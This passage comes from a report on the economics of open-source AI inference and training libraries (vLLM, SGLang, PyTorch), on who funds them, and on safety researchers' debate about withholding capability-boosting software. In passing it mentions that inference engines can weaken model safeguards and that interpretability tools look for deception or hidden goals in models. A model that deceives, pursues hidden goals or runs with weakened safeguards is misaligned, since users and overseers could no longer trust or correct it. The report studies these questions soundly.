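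Patel and colleagues report that, in one configuration, turning on multi-token prediction (MTP) cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. Savings are smaller with large batches, because the arithmetic units have less idle time to fill. They can also be smaller for mixture-of-experts models, because the tokens MTP guesses may need different experts and the chips then have to read more parameters.

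### Spreading the work over many chips

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share chips. If someone submits a long document, everyone else's answers may stall while the chips process it. Large operators avoid this by running the two phases on separate machines and sending the KV cache from the prefill machines to the decode machines. They can then tune and resize each group separately.

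The separation helps only if the software is good enough. On AMD's MI355X chips in early 2026, Patel and colleagues found that separation beat a single server only with large batches and low speeds per user. They attributed this to poorly optimized kernels.

Expert parallelism, which is also used to split models during training, reduces repeated reading of the same parameters. For example, DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion parameters. If an operator runs it on 32 chips divided into four groups of eight, each group needs its own copy of the model, and together they may read 2.7 trillion parameters per step. If all 32 chips share one copy, they read about 670 billion in total, or about 21 billion each, and have more memory left for the cache.

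As in training, this adds traffic between chips and loads them unevenly. vLLM uses two methods from DeepSeek to deal with these problems. It splits a batch in two so that it can send data for one half over the network while computing the other, and it regularly rearranges the experts to even out the load. With few users, the load is too uneven for this approach to work well, and splitting every layer across the chips is usually faster.

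Patel and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use separate prefill and wide expert parallelism. Less advanced developers can therefore get the same general methods for free, although the three labs' own versions may be better.

### What a million tokens costs

In December 2025, vLLM's developers reported a sustained 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for a DeepSeek model running across several servers. Earlier tests had reached about 1,500, and the developers credit the increase to better software. The cost per million tokens is

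chip price per hour / (tokens per second × 3,600 / 1,000,000)

An H200 at 2,200 tokens per second processes about 7.9 million tokens an hour. If it costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.38.

| Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5.4 million | $0.56 |
| 2,200 | 7.9 million | $0.38 |
| 4,400 | 15.8 million | $0.19 |

Doubling the throughput halves the cost, because the chip costs the same per hour however much work it does. The $3 hourly rate is an assumption. SemiAnalysis uses the same formula with $1.41 an hour for an H200, based on its own estimates, which would lower the cost to $0.18.

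The $0.38 estimate also assumes that the chips are always busy. If demand fills only half their capacity, it doubles to $0.76. The estimate excludes staff, failed machines and the cost of training the model. It may also exclude the cost of the prefill chips. For systems that run prefill separately, SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark divides output tokens by the number of decode chips alone, and vLLM's figure may do the same.

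Generating output tokens costs much more than processing input tokens, which makes it hard to compare figures that give a single cost per token. Patel and colleagues estimated that Crusoe, a company that hosts DeepSeek R1, spends at most $0.226 per million input tokens and $2.955 per million output tokens, assuming it used H200s and current techniques. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* gives a cost of only $0.10 per million tokens, but eight out of nine tokens in that test are input tokens.

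A host whose costs fall can keep the savings as profit instead of lowering its prices. Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens, well above the estimated costs. But when the software is free, rival hosts can make the same savings and undercut a company that keeps them. This competition is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can host. *vLLM vs. SGLang* (Clyburn, 2026) reports that such models handled almost 80% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in September 2026, up from less than 10% the previous December, though Vercel's customers may not be typical.

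### InferenceX and gains on unchanged hardware

InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, measures how fast popular inference engines run on different chips. SemiAnalysis publishes the code and reruns the tests as new software comes out. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* describes nightly runs on hundreds of chips, using settings the chip makers recommend. If throughput rises for the same model on the same chip, better software or better settings must have caused it.

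*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked one large model after its release in April 2026. At a fixed speed of 50 tokens per second for each user, vLLM's throughput on B200 chips rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt of power in about six weeks, so the same chips and electricity did about 1.7 times the work.

Other results for the same model show larger gains but are less useful as a guide. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a fivefold increase between April and June, from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per chip, but only the later run used speculative decoding. On AMD's MI355X, SemiAnalysis recorded a rise from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip in 26 days, but the starting speed was too slow for a real service.

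A small fault can account for a large part of such a gain. When vLLM split the model Kimi K2.5 across eight MI355X chips, each chip got 8 attention heads. AMD's fast attention kernel needed 16, so vLLM fell back on a much slower one. A single change to vLLM fixed this by padding the 8 heads to 16. Together with updated settings, it raised peak throughput 7.7-fold in 25 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*.

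Updates improve performance much less once the software suits the chip. Patel and colleagues saw no change in performance over four months for DeepSeek R1 on a single H200 server with NVIDIA's engine, TensorRT-LLM, which was already close to the hardware's limit. Gains can also depend heavily on how many requests the engine handles at once. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* compares two runs that differ only in the version of SGLang. Throughput rose 79% with 4 requests at a time, but 3% with 64 and 16% with 128.

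SemiAnalysis attributes the 79% gain mainly to faster decode steps, but the time per output token was 9.2 milliseconds in both versions. A shorter wait before the first token would explain the figures better. An operator with a full server would have gained far less than 79%.

NVIDIA's results in MLPerf, a separate industry benchmark, are consistent with the larger InferenceX gains. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that software raised DeepSeek R1's throughput 2.77-fold in six months on the same type of GB300 system. Together, the tests suggest that software can double or triple the output of a new chip or model within months, after which the gains slow.

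InferenceX may also speed up the improvements it measures. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to shared serving software that developers made using AgentX, the benchmark's newer agent test, as a guide. The older test uses random text and turns off prefix reuse, so it gives developers no reason to improve prefix reuse.

### Cheap inference as a training input

Developers also use inference engines to make better models, for instance to generate the attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer wants 10 trillion tokens of attempts and has 1,000 H200s. At 2,200 tokens per second per chip, generating them takes 53 days. At 4,400, it takes 26 days, or the developer can generate twice as many tokens in the same 53 days. A real run would take longer, because chips also score the attempts and update the model, and some will sit idle while the longest attempts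 finish.

Many of the techniques that make serving cheaper also work in reinforcement learning. The model usually makes several attempts at the same problem, and these can share the cache for the prompt. DeepSeek V4 uses 4-bit numbers both to generate attempts during training and to answer users, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*. LMSYS's *Win on TCO*, by engineers from AMD and the SGLang project, describes a way to move data between chips without taking time from the arithmetic units. The engineers developed it for serving, but it sped up training by about 10% in an early test in DeepSpeed, and they are looking at using it in the reinforcement-learning library Miles.

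Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, has a similar cost structure. Developers usually throw away part of this text. If they keep one token in ten, each million tokens they keep costs $3.80 at the $0.38 rate, and 100 billion tokens cost $380,000. Doubling the throughput would halve that cost, or let developers filter more strictly for the same money.

Agents use even more tokens, most of them input. In AgentX's DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and the median answer had only 413. Training a model to work as an agent takes many practice sessions, each with tens or hundreds of such requests. A session with 100 requests of that size would have 8.8 million input tokens, which would cost about $2 at Patel and colleagues' estimate of $0.226 per million. If the engine reuses 90% of the input and reuse costs almost nothing, the input would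 cost about $0.20. Over a million sessions, prefix reuse would save about $1.8 million.

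## Who pays for and maintains the libraries

Companies pay for most of the work on the major AI libraries. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) traced who wrote PyTorch from its public release to 2024. Meta's employees made 71% of the changes, employees of other companies 18%, and everyone else 11%. The last group includes academics and volunteers, but also people who used a private email address and may well have been working for a company.

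These companies don't charge for PyTorch. Most of them either sell something that customers use with it, or need it for their own products.

### Selling what goes with the library

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other, so a company can gain by giving one away and charging for the other. Chipmakers do this with software. Suppose a customer has $10 million a year to spend on running a model, and the only good inference engine costs $1 million a year, leaving $9 million for chips. If a chipmaker's engineers help make a free engine just as good, the customer can spend all $10 million on chips, and so can every similar customer.

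Better software can also reduce chip sales, because a customer with a fixed amount of work needs half as many chips if throughput doubles. The effect on sales depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If halving the cost makes customers process 2.8 times as many tokens, they need 1.4 times as many chips, but if they process only 1.4 times as many tokens, they need 0.7 times as many.

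Even a chipmaker that expected lower total demand would have a reason to contribute, because customers avoid chips that run the popular libraries badly. For example, until a small fix let vLLM use AMD's fast attention kernel for Kimi K2.5, AMD's hardware looked far worse than it was.

Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, interviewed ten company employees who had contributed to PyTorch, Google's framework TensorFlow or Hugging Face's model library Transformers. One said their team's "very first goal" was to make PyTorch work well on the company's own GPUs. Another said that Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA both want PyTorch to run well, because people rent Amazon's servers to train their models and buy NVIDIA's cards.

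Google's contributions to PyTorch clearly illustrate this motive. Google owns TensorFlow, which was PyTorch's main rival at the time, but it also designs AI chips called TPUs. Yue and Nagle found that almost all of Google's changes went into the package that lets PyTorch run on TPUs.

NVIDIA contributes to open-source libraries but keeps its CUDA toolkit proprietary. The libraries attract users to NVIDIA's chips, and developers whose kernels depend on CUDA have to do extra work to switch to another company's chips.

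### Users who share the upkeep

Meta benefits from PyTorch mainly as a user. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling shareholders that PyTorch's popularity has "been very valuable for us". When outside researchers write their models in PyTorch, Meta's engineers can use those models without converting them first. PyTorch's popularity also helps Meta hire, since many applicants already know the library.

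Meta also pays the software consultancy Quansight to maintain PyTorch, according to Osborne and colleagues' interviewees, one of whom guessed that this costs less than using Meta's own engineers. Between April 2020 and September 2023, 22 people at Quansight made 3,703 changes to PyTorch, nearly as many as the 4,028 made by 65 people at NVIDIA. Sorting contributors by employer therefore makes some of the work Meta pays for look like outside help.

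Smaller users contribute mostly when something breaks. Four of the ten interviewees had sent in fixes for bugs they ran into at work. A company that keeps such a fix to itself has to add it again to every new version. If the project accepts the fix into the shared main version, its maintainers look after it from then on. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to share routine repairs, though not necessarily anything that gives them an edge over competitors.

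Chinese companies made few changes to PyTorch in this period. Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent and ByteDance together made 60 in three and a half years. Huawei joined the board of PyTorch's foundation in October 2023. It makes its own AI chips, so it has much the same reason as AMD to want PyTorch to run well on its hardware. Chinese developers contribute more visibly through their own projects, such as the kernels that DeepSeek publishes.

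### Rivals in the same project

Competitors often work on the same library, but some of their cooperation takes place in private. The interviewee from the GPU team said the team met with Meta every two weeks and the two sides exchanged plans for unreleased products. If a bug in AMD's code slowed the team down, the team would ask Meta to make AMD stay within its own part of PyTorch. The interviewee also found other chipmakers' proposals hard to follow because they referred to products that outsiders knew nothing about.

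Hugging Face has similar private arrangements with companies that release models, including Meta and Stability AI. These arrangements let it offer day-0 support, meaning its library can run a new model on the day of release. An interviewee said Hugging Face couldn't leave this to volunteers because being first brings large advantages.

Osborne and colleagues' data end in September 2022, when each of the three libraries was still controlled by a single company. That company's staff wrote about 80% of the changes to its library, and the company could change the library's rules without asking anyone. Hugging Face later changed the rules of another of its projects, the inference engine text-generation-inference, by replacing its open-source license with a restrictive one. According to an interviewee at a startup that used the engine, a handful of companies responded by continuing to develop the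 last open-source version themselves. The startup also stopped contributing to Hugging Face's other projects. Hugging Face returned the engine to an open-source license in 2024.

### PyTorch's move to a foundation

In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation, run by the nonprofit Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA joined Meta on the PyTorch Foundation's board. The move changed who could decide on PyTorch's future, but anyone who could use it before still could because its license stayed the same. Yue and Nagle used this change in control to test how much control matters to contributors.

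They expected chipmakers to respond most, because of the hold-up problem. Suppose Intel spends $5 million on making PyTorch run well on its chips. If Meta then drops support for those chips, most of that money is wasted. Intel might hesitate to spend it while Meta alone decides which chips PyTorch supports. A company that builds a chatbot with PyTorch risks much less, because it uses only the standard commands, which Meta is unlikely to change much, and the license guarantees that it can keep using them.

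Yue and Nagle collected every change to PyTorch and its related projects from April 2020 to September 2023 and identified the employers of the 4,138 contributors as well as they could. For each month, they recorded whether each person had made at least one change. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because some companies already knew about the plan. Their estimates imply the following shares of people active in an average month:

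| Group | People | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chipmakers | 265 | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Clouds and app developers | 304 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 2,167 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Chipmakers' activity roughly doubled, from about 26 active people a month to 53. Yue and Nagle give the increase as 47.1%, mainly because they divide by the level after the change instead of the level before it. Cloud providers and app developers became slightly less active, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. For all outside companies together, Yue and Nagle report a 25.7% rise, calculated the same way, but this estimate is not statistically significant for the period after the move.

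The evidence for a fall at Meta is weaker. Meta's activity dropped sharply after the announcement, but from an unusually high level during the transition, and it ended up close to its earlier average. The change is not significant in the main analysis, but becomes significant if the comparison starts later, because Meta's activity had been rising beforehand. Nagle (2024) summarized an earlier version of the research as showing a "significant decrease" at Meta, while the 2025 draft calls it "small". Meta also chose to make the move, perhaps because it already planned to spend less on PyTorch, so the move may not have caused the drop.

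The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the announcement, could also explain the chipmakers' increase, because it could have made every chipmaker more interested in AI software. Yue and Nagle checked this by looking at TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Chipmakers did not become more active there relative to other companies, which suggests that a general rush into AI was not the cause. The test is less convincing if chipmakers moved engineers from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and Yue and Nagle acknowledge that competition between the two frameworks could affect their results.

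Google, Intel and Apple all contributed more to PyTorch after the change. NVIDIA, which had been working on it for years, was the only major chipmaker that did not increase its contributions. The foundation therefore seems to have helped mainly NVIDIA's challengers, whose work gives PyTorch users a wider choice of chips.

Meta also gave up less control than the announcement might suggest. The foundation's board handles business matters, while the same maintainers stayed in charge of the code. As of July 2024, only Meta employees could add changes to the main version, because Meta ran its own products directly from it. Chipmakers increased their work anyway, perhaps because a seat on the board was enough to reassure them or because they trusted that Meta would not go against so many large companies.

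The total number of active contributors rose from about 310 a month to 355. This count includes someone who fixed a typo and someone who worked on PyTorch full-time equally, so it doesn't measure how much more work got done. Nagle's laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation, though according to the paper, the foundation had no say in the research.

### Why other companies donate projects

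Companies have given many AI projects to foundations, and PyTorch is the best known. Osborne examined 43 donations to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022, including PyTorch, and received survey answers from the maintainers of 16 projects. All 16 said that attracting new contributors was an important reason for the donation. Getting more people to use the software mattered to 88% of them, and influencing industry standards to 63%. One maintainer said that developers at other companies avoid projects owned by a possible competitor because they don't trust those projects to stay open.

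Donors do not always get the help they hope for. One maintainer had to reject outside contributions because they weren't good enough, and another said that training new contributors takes time and money.

Individual developers, rather than managers, drove the decision to donate in 38% of the projects. The creator of Ludwig, a library for building AI models, gave it to a foundation so that it would survive a reorganization at his company and his own departure.

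The survey is small, and people who have just given something away may describe their reasons in flattering terms. Osborne also worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor. None of PyTorch's maintainers replied, so accounts of Meta's reasons are still partly guesswork. Some maintainers of other projects thought Meta wanted to finish off TensorFlow by getting the rest of the industry to support PyTorch.

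### The foundation and the startups in 2026

The PyTorch Foundation now also hosts DeepSpeed and vLLM. By the end of 2024, companies including Arm, Hugging Face, Huawei, IBM, Intel and Snowflake had joined its board. Many members sell or rent out chips, so they benefit if customers can run any model on that hardware.

vLLM has grown too large for its original authors to maintain in their spare time. It began in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026), in *Investing in Inferact*, count more than 2,000 contributors over the project's lifetime, but only about 50 core developers. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that gave vLLM a grant in 2023 and has now invested in Inferact, a company that several of its lead maintainers founded.

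Inferact raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $800 million, according to its law firm, Cooley (2026). If an experienced engineer costs $500,000 a year, the $150 million would pay for all 50 core developers for six years. Bornstein and colleagues write that Inferact's main goal for the foreseeable future is to support the free version of vLLM. The company also plans to build a commercial engine.

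The wide use of vLLM helps explain the investors' interest. Bornstein and colleagues say it runs on more than 400,000 GPUs at any moment. At $2 an hour each, those GPUs would cost about $7 billion a year to rent, so making vLLM 1% faster could save its users about $70 million a year. Each user would get only a small part of that saving and so has little reason to fund the improvement alone. A company that could charge many users a small amount each would have a large business.

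Inferact could charge for making vLLM easier to run while keeping the engine itself free. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reports hints of a paid service that would run vLLM for customers so that they don't have to manage servers. A job advertisement also mentions tools for monitoring, troubleshooting and recovering from failures. Large operators need such tools, and Inferact would have less reason to add them to the free version if customers were paying for them. Inferact has promised to keep adding speed improvements and support for new models and chips to free vLLM, and these matter most to anyone trying to catch up with the leading laboratories.

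A similar company, RadixArk, is behind the inference engine SGLang, which its team helped develop. RadixArk raised $100 million in 2026 at a valuation of $400 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026). Its investors include NVIDIA, AMD and the chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom. The software company Databricks has invested in both RadixArk and Inferact, the companies behind the two leading free engines. RadixArk also published the reinforcement-learning library Miles and is building commercial tools on SGLang and Miles.

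Venture capital funds a lot of engineering quickly, but investors eventually want a return. If too few customers pay, a startup may put more features behind a paywall or stop work on the free version. It cannot take back code already published under an open-source license. Hugging Face changed the license of its engine on its own, but Inferact would find that harder to do with vLLM because the PyTorch Foundation hosts the project.

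### Universities and governments

Universities often pay for the early work, before anyone knows whether a library will succeed. Researchers gain papers and a reputation, and students learn skills that companies want. A university can also earn money later. The UC Berkeley Chancellor's Fund invested in Inferact, so Berkeley may profit from software that began in one of its laboratories.

Governments have paid for AI libraries too, though usually on a smaller scale. *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development* (Osborne, 2024) studies scikit-learn, a popular library for machine learning methods simpler than large language models. The French research institute Inria had spent an estimated €1.5 million on it over 13 years. In November 2021, the French government announced a €32 million grant to expand scikit-learn and develop related tools.

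The grant shows why public money is hard to use for this purpose. Officials first wanted scikit-learn to become a French alternative to PyTorch and TensorFlow. The maintainers refused because that was not their specialty and they wanted enough money for maintenance. The government also asked them to create free tools without competing with French companies, which is difficult when those companies sell similar tools. Seventeen months after the announcement, the money had not arrived.

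Scikit-learn is a community project with public funding, and companies can also support it by paying €30,000 to €100,000 a year to join its consortium. Members advise on the project's plans but can't overrule the maintainers when the maintainers agree. NVIDIA joined and also pays a full-time maintainer. That maintainer is making scikit-learn work with NVIDIA's GPUs, which helps the company sell them.

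### What the software is worth

In their 2024 paper *The Value of Open Source Software*, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that writing all widely used open-source software, of all kinds, once would cost about $4.15 billion. They estimated that the total would be about $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the software had to write its own copy.

The higher figure is about 2,100 times the lower one because it counts the same work again for every user. If a library costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it, it adds $1 million to the lower figure and $2 billion to the higher one. The lower figure leaves out almost all the benefit of sharing, and the higher one probably exaggerates it. Without free software, some companies would buy a version from someone else instead of writing their own, and others would manage without.

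The cost of rewriting a library can overstate how much its users save, and this is particularly clear with inference engines. Without vLLM, a company with eight GPUs would buy an engine or pay another company to run the model rather than pay a team to write its own engine. By using vLLM, it saves the price of the next best option, which could be far below the cost of rewriting vLLM.

We can learn little about AI libraries in particular from either total. Hoffmann and colleagues studied software in general, and their data predate vLLM and SGLang. The cost of writing code once is also a poor guide to the cost of an inference engine, because its developers have to keep changing it for new models and chips. Both totals measure only costs that users avoid. If a free engine saves a fraudster $10,000, that would count as a $10,000 benefit, with the victims' losses left out.

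### Goodwill and underfunded work

The work that matters most for training and running large models depends fairly little on goodwill. Chipmakers need new models to run fast on their chips, and large users want to lower their costs. These incentives would remain even if every volunteer left, but they could change if, for instance, a chipmaker decided to keep its best software for its own customers. PyTorch would also have trouble replacing Meta, whose employees have written most of it.

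Goodwill matters more for work that doesn't help any one company sell something. Osborne and colleagues interviewed someone who had improved how PyTorch tests the code examples in its documentation. This person treats such work as a hobby and doesn't charge an employer for it, and PyTorch's maintainers still occasionally ask them for advice.

Reviewing other people's code also takes time. If each of the 584 changes in vLLM's v0.28.0 release took two hours to check, the release would have needed about seven months of one person's full-time work. A company that contributes a feature benefits from it but leaves much of the checking to others. Scikit-learn's community manager told Osborne that contributions from large companies are useful but create more work for the maintainers, and that he would rather these companies paid for a maintainer.

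Testing becomes harder as the number of models and chips grows. Fifty models on six types of chip make 300 combinations, before counting different server sizes and settings. NVIDIA has a good reason to test a popular model on its newest chip, but a rare model on an old chip may have no sponsor. Pape and colleagues found that an engine can weaken a model's safeguards, and companies are less likely to notice this than to notice that an engine is slow.

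Some of the least visible software is maintained by very few people. A scikit-learn maintainer told Osborne that only two people looked after OpenBLAS, which does fast matrix arithmetic for many scientific programs. An NVIDIA manager said worries about unmaintained software kept him up at night. He mentioned NumPy, a basic Python library for numerical work, which had lacked enough maintenance for some time.

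Security tends to get money after something has gone wrong. In late 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of companies used to log their software's activity. The White House held a meeting on open-source security a few weeks later, and Germany set up a fund for open-source maintenance in 2022, with €11.5 million for its first year. Company funds for open-source projects typically give a project no more than $10,000 over a year, which would pay for about a week of work by an engineer who costs $500,000 a year.

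## The view that safety-minded organizations should hold back

Some AI safety researchers think their field should publish less, because whatever they publish also reaches the developers they worry about. Most of them have made this argument about research results, so applying it to libraries is an extension. An organization that accepted it for libraries would keep a faster kernel to itself, or not write one, even while chipmakers and large users went on contributing.

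### Research that takes time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, gave one of the main reasons for holding back in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He imagines that making a highly capable AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those person-years in parallel. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them, because each step depends on the one before.

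Even with unlimited staff, the research then takes 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the researchers finish a year early, but work that brings it forward by two years makes them finish a year late, even though they have completed the other 900 person-years. Soares calls the speedup in this case "a death sentence". He expects the slow problems to be conceptual ones, which may need a new generation of researchers who grew up with the previous generation's half-right ideas.

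The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If dangerous AI is only ten years away, the research can't finish in time with or without the speedup. Readers of the post also questioned whether safety research is so sequential. One noted that engineers can divide their work more easily than mathematicians, and another hoped that each generation of safe AI would help researchers with the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* supports Soares's general point that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work. But it also gives teams of AI agents as an example of a technology that makes work easier to divide, so the 25 years may not be fixed.

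### Publishing less

Tamsin Leake's post on the forum LessWrong, *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), went further than Soares. Leake, who heads research at the small safety group Orthogonal, argued that researchers should share almost all their ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues. Her reasoning was that far more people, with more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, so a result equally useful to everyone mostly helps those building it. She also argued that repeating an idea that is already public can do harm by spreading it further, and that even a small harmful effect is not acceptable.

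Leake also applied the argument to software. *Cyborg software should be open* discusses an interface its author had built for reading and writing with language models. The author thought it would help safety researchers more than others, who mostly write code, and hoped that an open tool would show the public how capable existing models already were. Leake replied that people who think "wow, AI is powerful, I will try to build some" would probably do more damage than frightened people could prevent. The author eventually agreed that such a tool should overwhelmingly favor safety research. An inference engine would not meet that test, because most of its users are serving customers.

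Critics of Leake's post said that useful insights are rare and that developers ignore most ideas until someone has tested them. Their argument is weaker for libraries, because a new kernel usually comes with test results and users can run it the same day. One critic made an exception for such work, saying people should reconsider publishing a tested trick that makes better use of GPUs.

An organization that holds back a kernel can also still publish it next year, whereas nobody can recall code once it is released. This favors waiting if the organization is unsure, though any safety research that needs the kernel has to wait too. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, which keep working without their developer. Libraries need constant updates, so an organization that stops contributing withdraws some of its help, but the method stays public and others can adapt it.

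Recent cases of restraint by AI companies have involved models. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported similar worries among staff at both companies. Neither case is evidence that a developer has held back a training library or an inference engine for safety reasons.

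### Agreements to slow down

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They would also restrict some research, because AI systems could otherwise keep advancing through "improvements to the algorithms and software used to train them". They propose binding law and don't discuss whether one organization should hold back on its own.

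They mainly worry that inspectors would lose track of the chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors who at first had to watch clusters of 10,000 chips would have to watch clusters of about 120 after four years.

Faster kernels let each chip do more operations per hour without reducing the total number required. The agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations at 50% utilization. At 20%, they would take five years, so better software could cut three years from a secret run. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because 16 chips are easier to use efficiently than thousands.

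Scher and colleagues also rely on the fact that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes it practical to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Free libraries could enlarge that group because they let people train large models without knowing how to write the training software.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, considers what happens if the leading developer pauses and a rival continues. It uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. A free library that doubled the rival's throughput would save it one halving, or about eight months, assuming the rival had no other way to get software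 that good.

Having more developers capable of building advanced AI also makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Carlsmith points out that two cautious rivals may each prefer to slow down if the other does, but a developer who dismisses the danger will go ahead regardless. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

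Carlsmith supports efforts to make restraint possible, but he thinks some versions could do more harm than good, for instance by concentrating power or letting authoritarian countries catch up. He also considers the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms "extremely scary".

### The capabilities-externalities standard

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has proposed a less sweeping rule than Leake's. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) observes that a method can improve a safety measure just by making the model better at everything. More accurate image classifiers, for example, also tend to be better at noticing unusual images. A method that improves both by the usual amount gives no more safety than ordinary progress would have. The paper calls the gain in general ability a "capabilities externality".

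Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve safety relative to general capability, and preferably to leave general capability almost unchanged. They say researchers should test a method's effect on both a safety goal and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on a standard benchmark. They think capability has mixed effects on safety and that plenty of other people already work on it, but they don't claim that it is bad in itself.

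The standard was written for safety research, but its checklist counts efficiency and scalability as general capabilities, so it can reasonably be applied to libraries too. It gives different results for three kinds of contribution.

A faster attention kernel makes every model cheaper to train or run but improves no safety measure. The tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest could miss this effect on capabilities, because a kernel like FlashAttention would not change a model's accuracy on a standard benchmark. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare what developers can achieve on the same budget with and without the kernel.

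The effect of fixing a bug in a training library depends on the bug. If the bug spoils long training runs, the fix helps everyone who trains large models and fails for the same reason as the kernel. The effect may be tiny, though, if someone else would have fixed the bug the next day. If the bug corrupts the records that researchers use to check a model for dangerous behavior, the fix improves safety with little effect on speed.

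A tool for reading a model's internal states probably passes this test. Researchers use such tools to look for signs of deception or hidden goals. In a later discussion on LessWrong, Hendrycks said he couldn't name a leading model that this kind of research had made more accurate, though others expected it to help people design better models eventually. If the tool's developers also write a general speedup to make it practical, they could publish the tool and keep the speedup private.

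Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the objection that researchers need more capable models to study some safety problems. They reply that other people will build those models anyway. The same reasoning weakens the case against publishing the kernel, because publishing it does little harm if others would soon write an equally fast one.

### The "small delays" reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, objected to the standard in the same discussion. He argued that refusing all safety work that also makes AI more useful would mean abandoning realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. Customers want reliable and honest models, so nearly any real progress on reliability or honesty makes AI easier to sell.

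Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored this side effect, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He preferred to weigh the two effects:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is how much safety progress a person would give up to avoid one unit of acceleration. If X is below 9, a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration is better than one that produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration. Someone who shares Soares's fear of losing time would choose a much higher X.

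Hendrycks agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what matters in the end. But he thought people under commercial pressure would talk themselves into convenient estimates of it, so a simple rule against externalities would work better in practice. He gave the example of InstructGPT, a model that an OpenAI safety team trained on human feedback, which he believed made ChatGPT arrive much earlier. Christiano blamed the excitement more on how OpenAI released ChatGPT.

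Christiano's reply is a good defense of the tool for reading internal states and of bug fixes that safety researchers make for their own experiments. It is a weaker defense of the attention kernel, because he was defending safety work that advances capabilities as a side effect, and a kernel is general engineering. He was more sympathetic to the view that researchers shouldn't deliberately advance capabilities in order to study safety sooner. An organization that withholds a kernel gives up a safety benefit only if safety researchers need the kernel.

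### Faster now, slower later

Christiano has also argued that some speedups lead to slower progress later, which partly offsets them. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he applies this argument to software that turns language models into agents. If developers make the easy improvements now, fewer will be left when investment rises. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day in this way would slow later progress by half a day, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

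Time gained later could be worth more than time lost now, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would take the problem more seriously. If a day later is worth two days now, getting half a day back makes up for the whole day lost, while getting a tenth of a day back makes up for only a fifth of it.

The argument could apply to libraries that improve utilization, because utilization can't exceed 100%. A developer at 20% can gain at most a factor of five, and after reaching 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. But new chips and model designs keep creating room for improvement. Christiano himself thought the argument mattered less for work on language model efficiency than for work on agents. He also expected less of the lost time to be regained later in areas that already attracted heavy investment, as inference engines now do. Even for agents, he advised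 against speeding up progress as a way to improve safety.

### Facts and judgments

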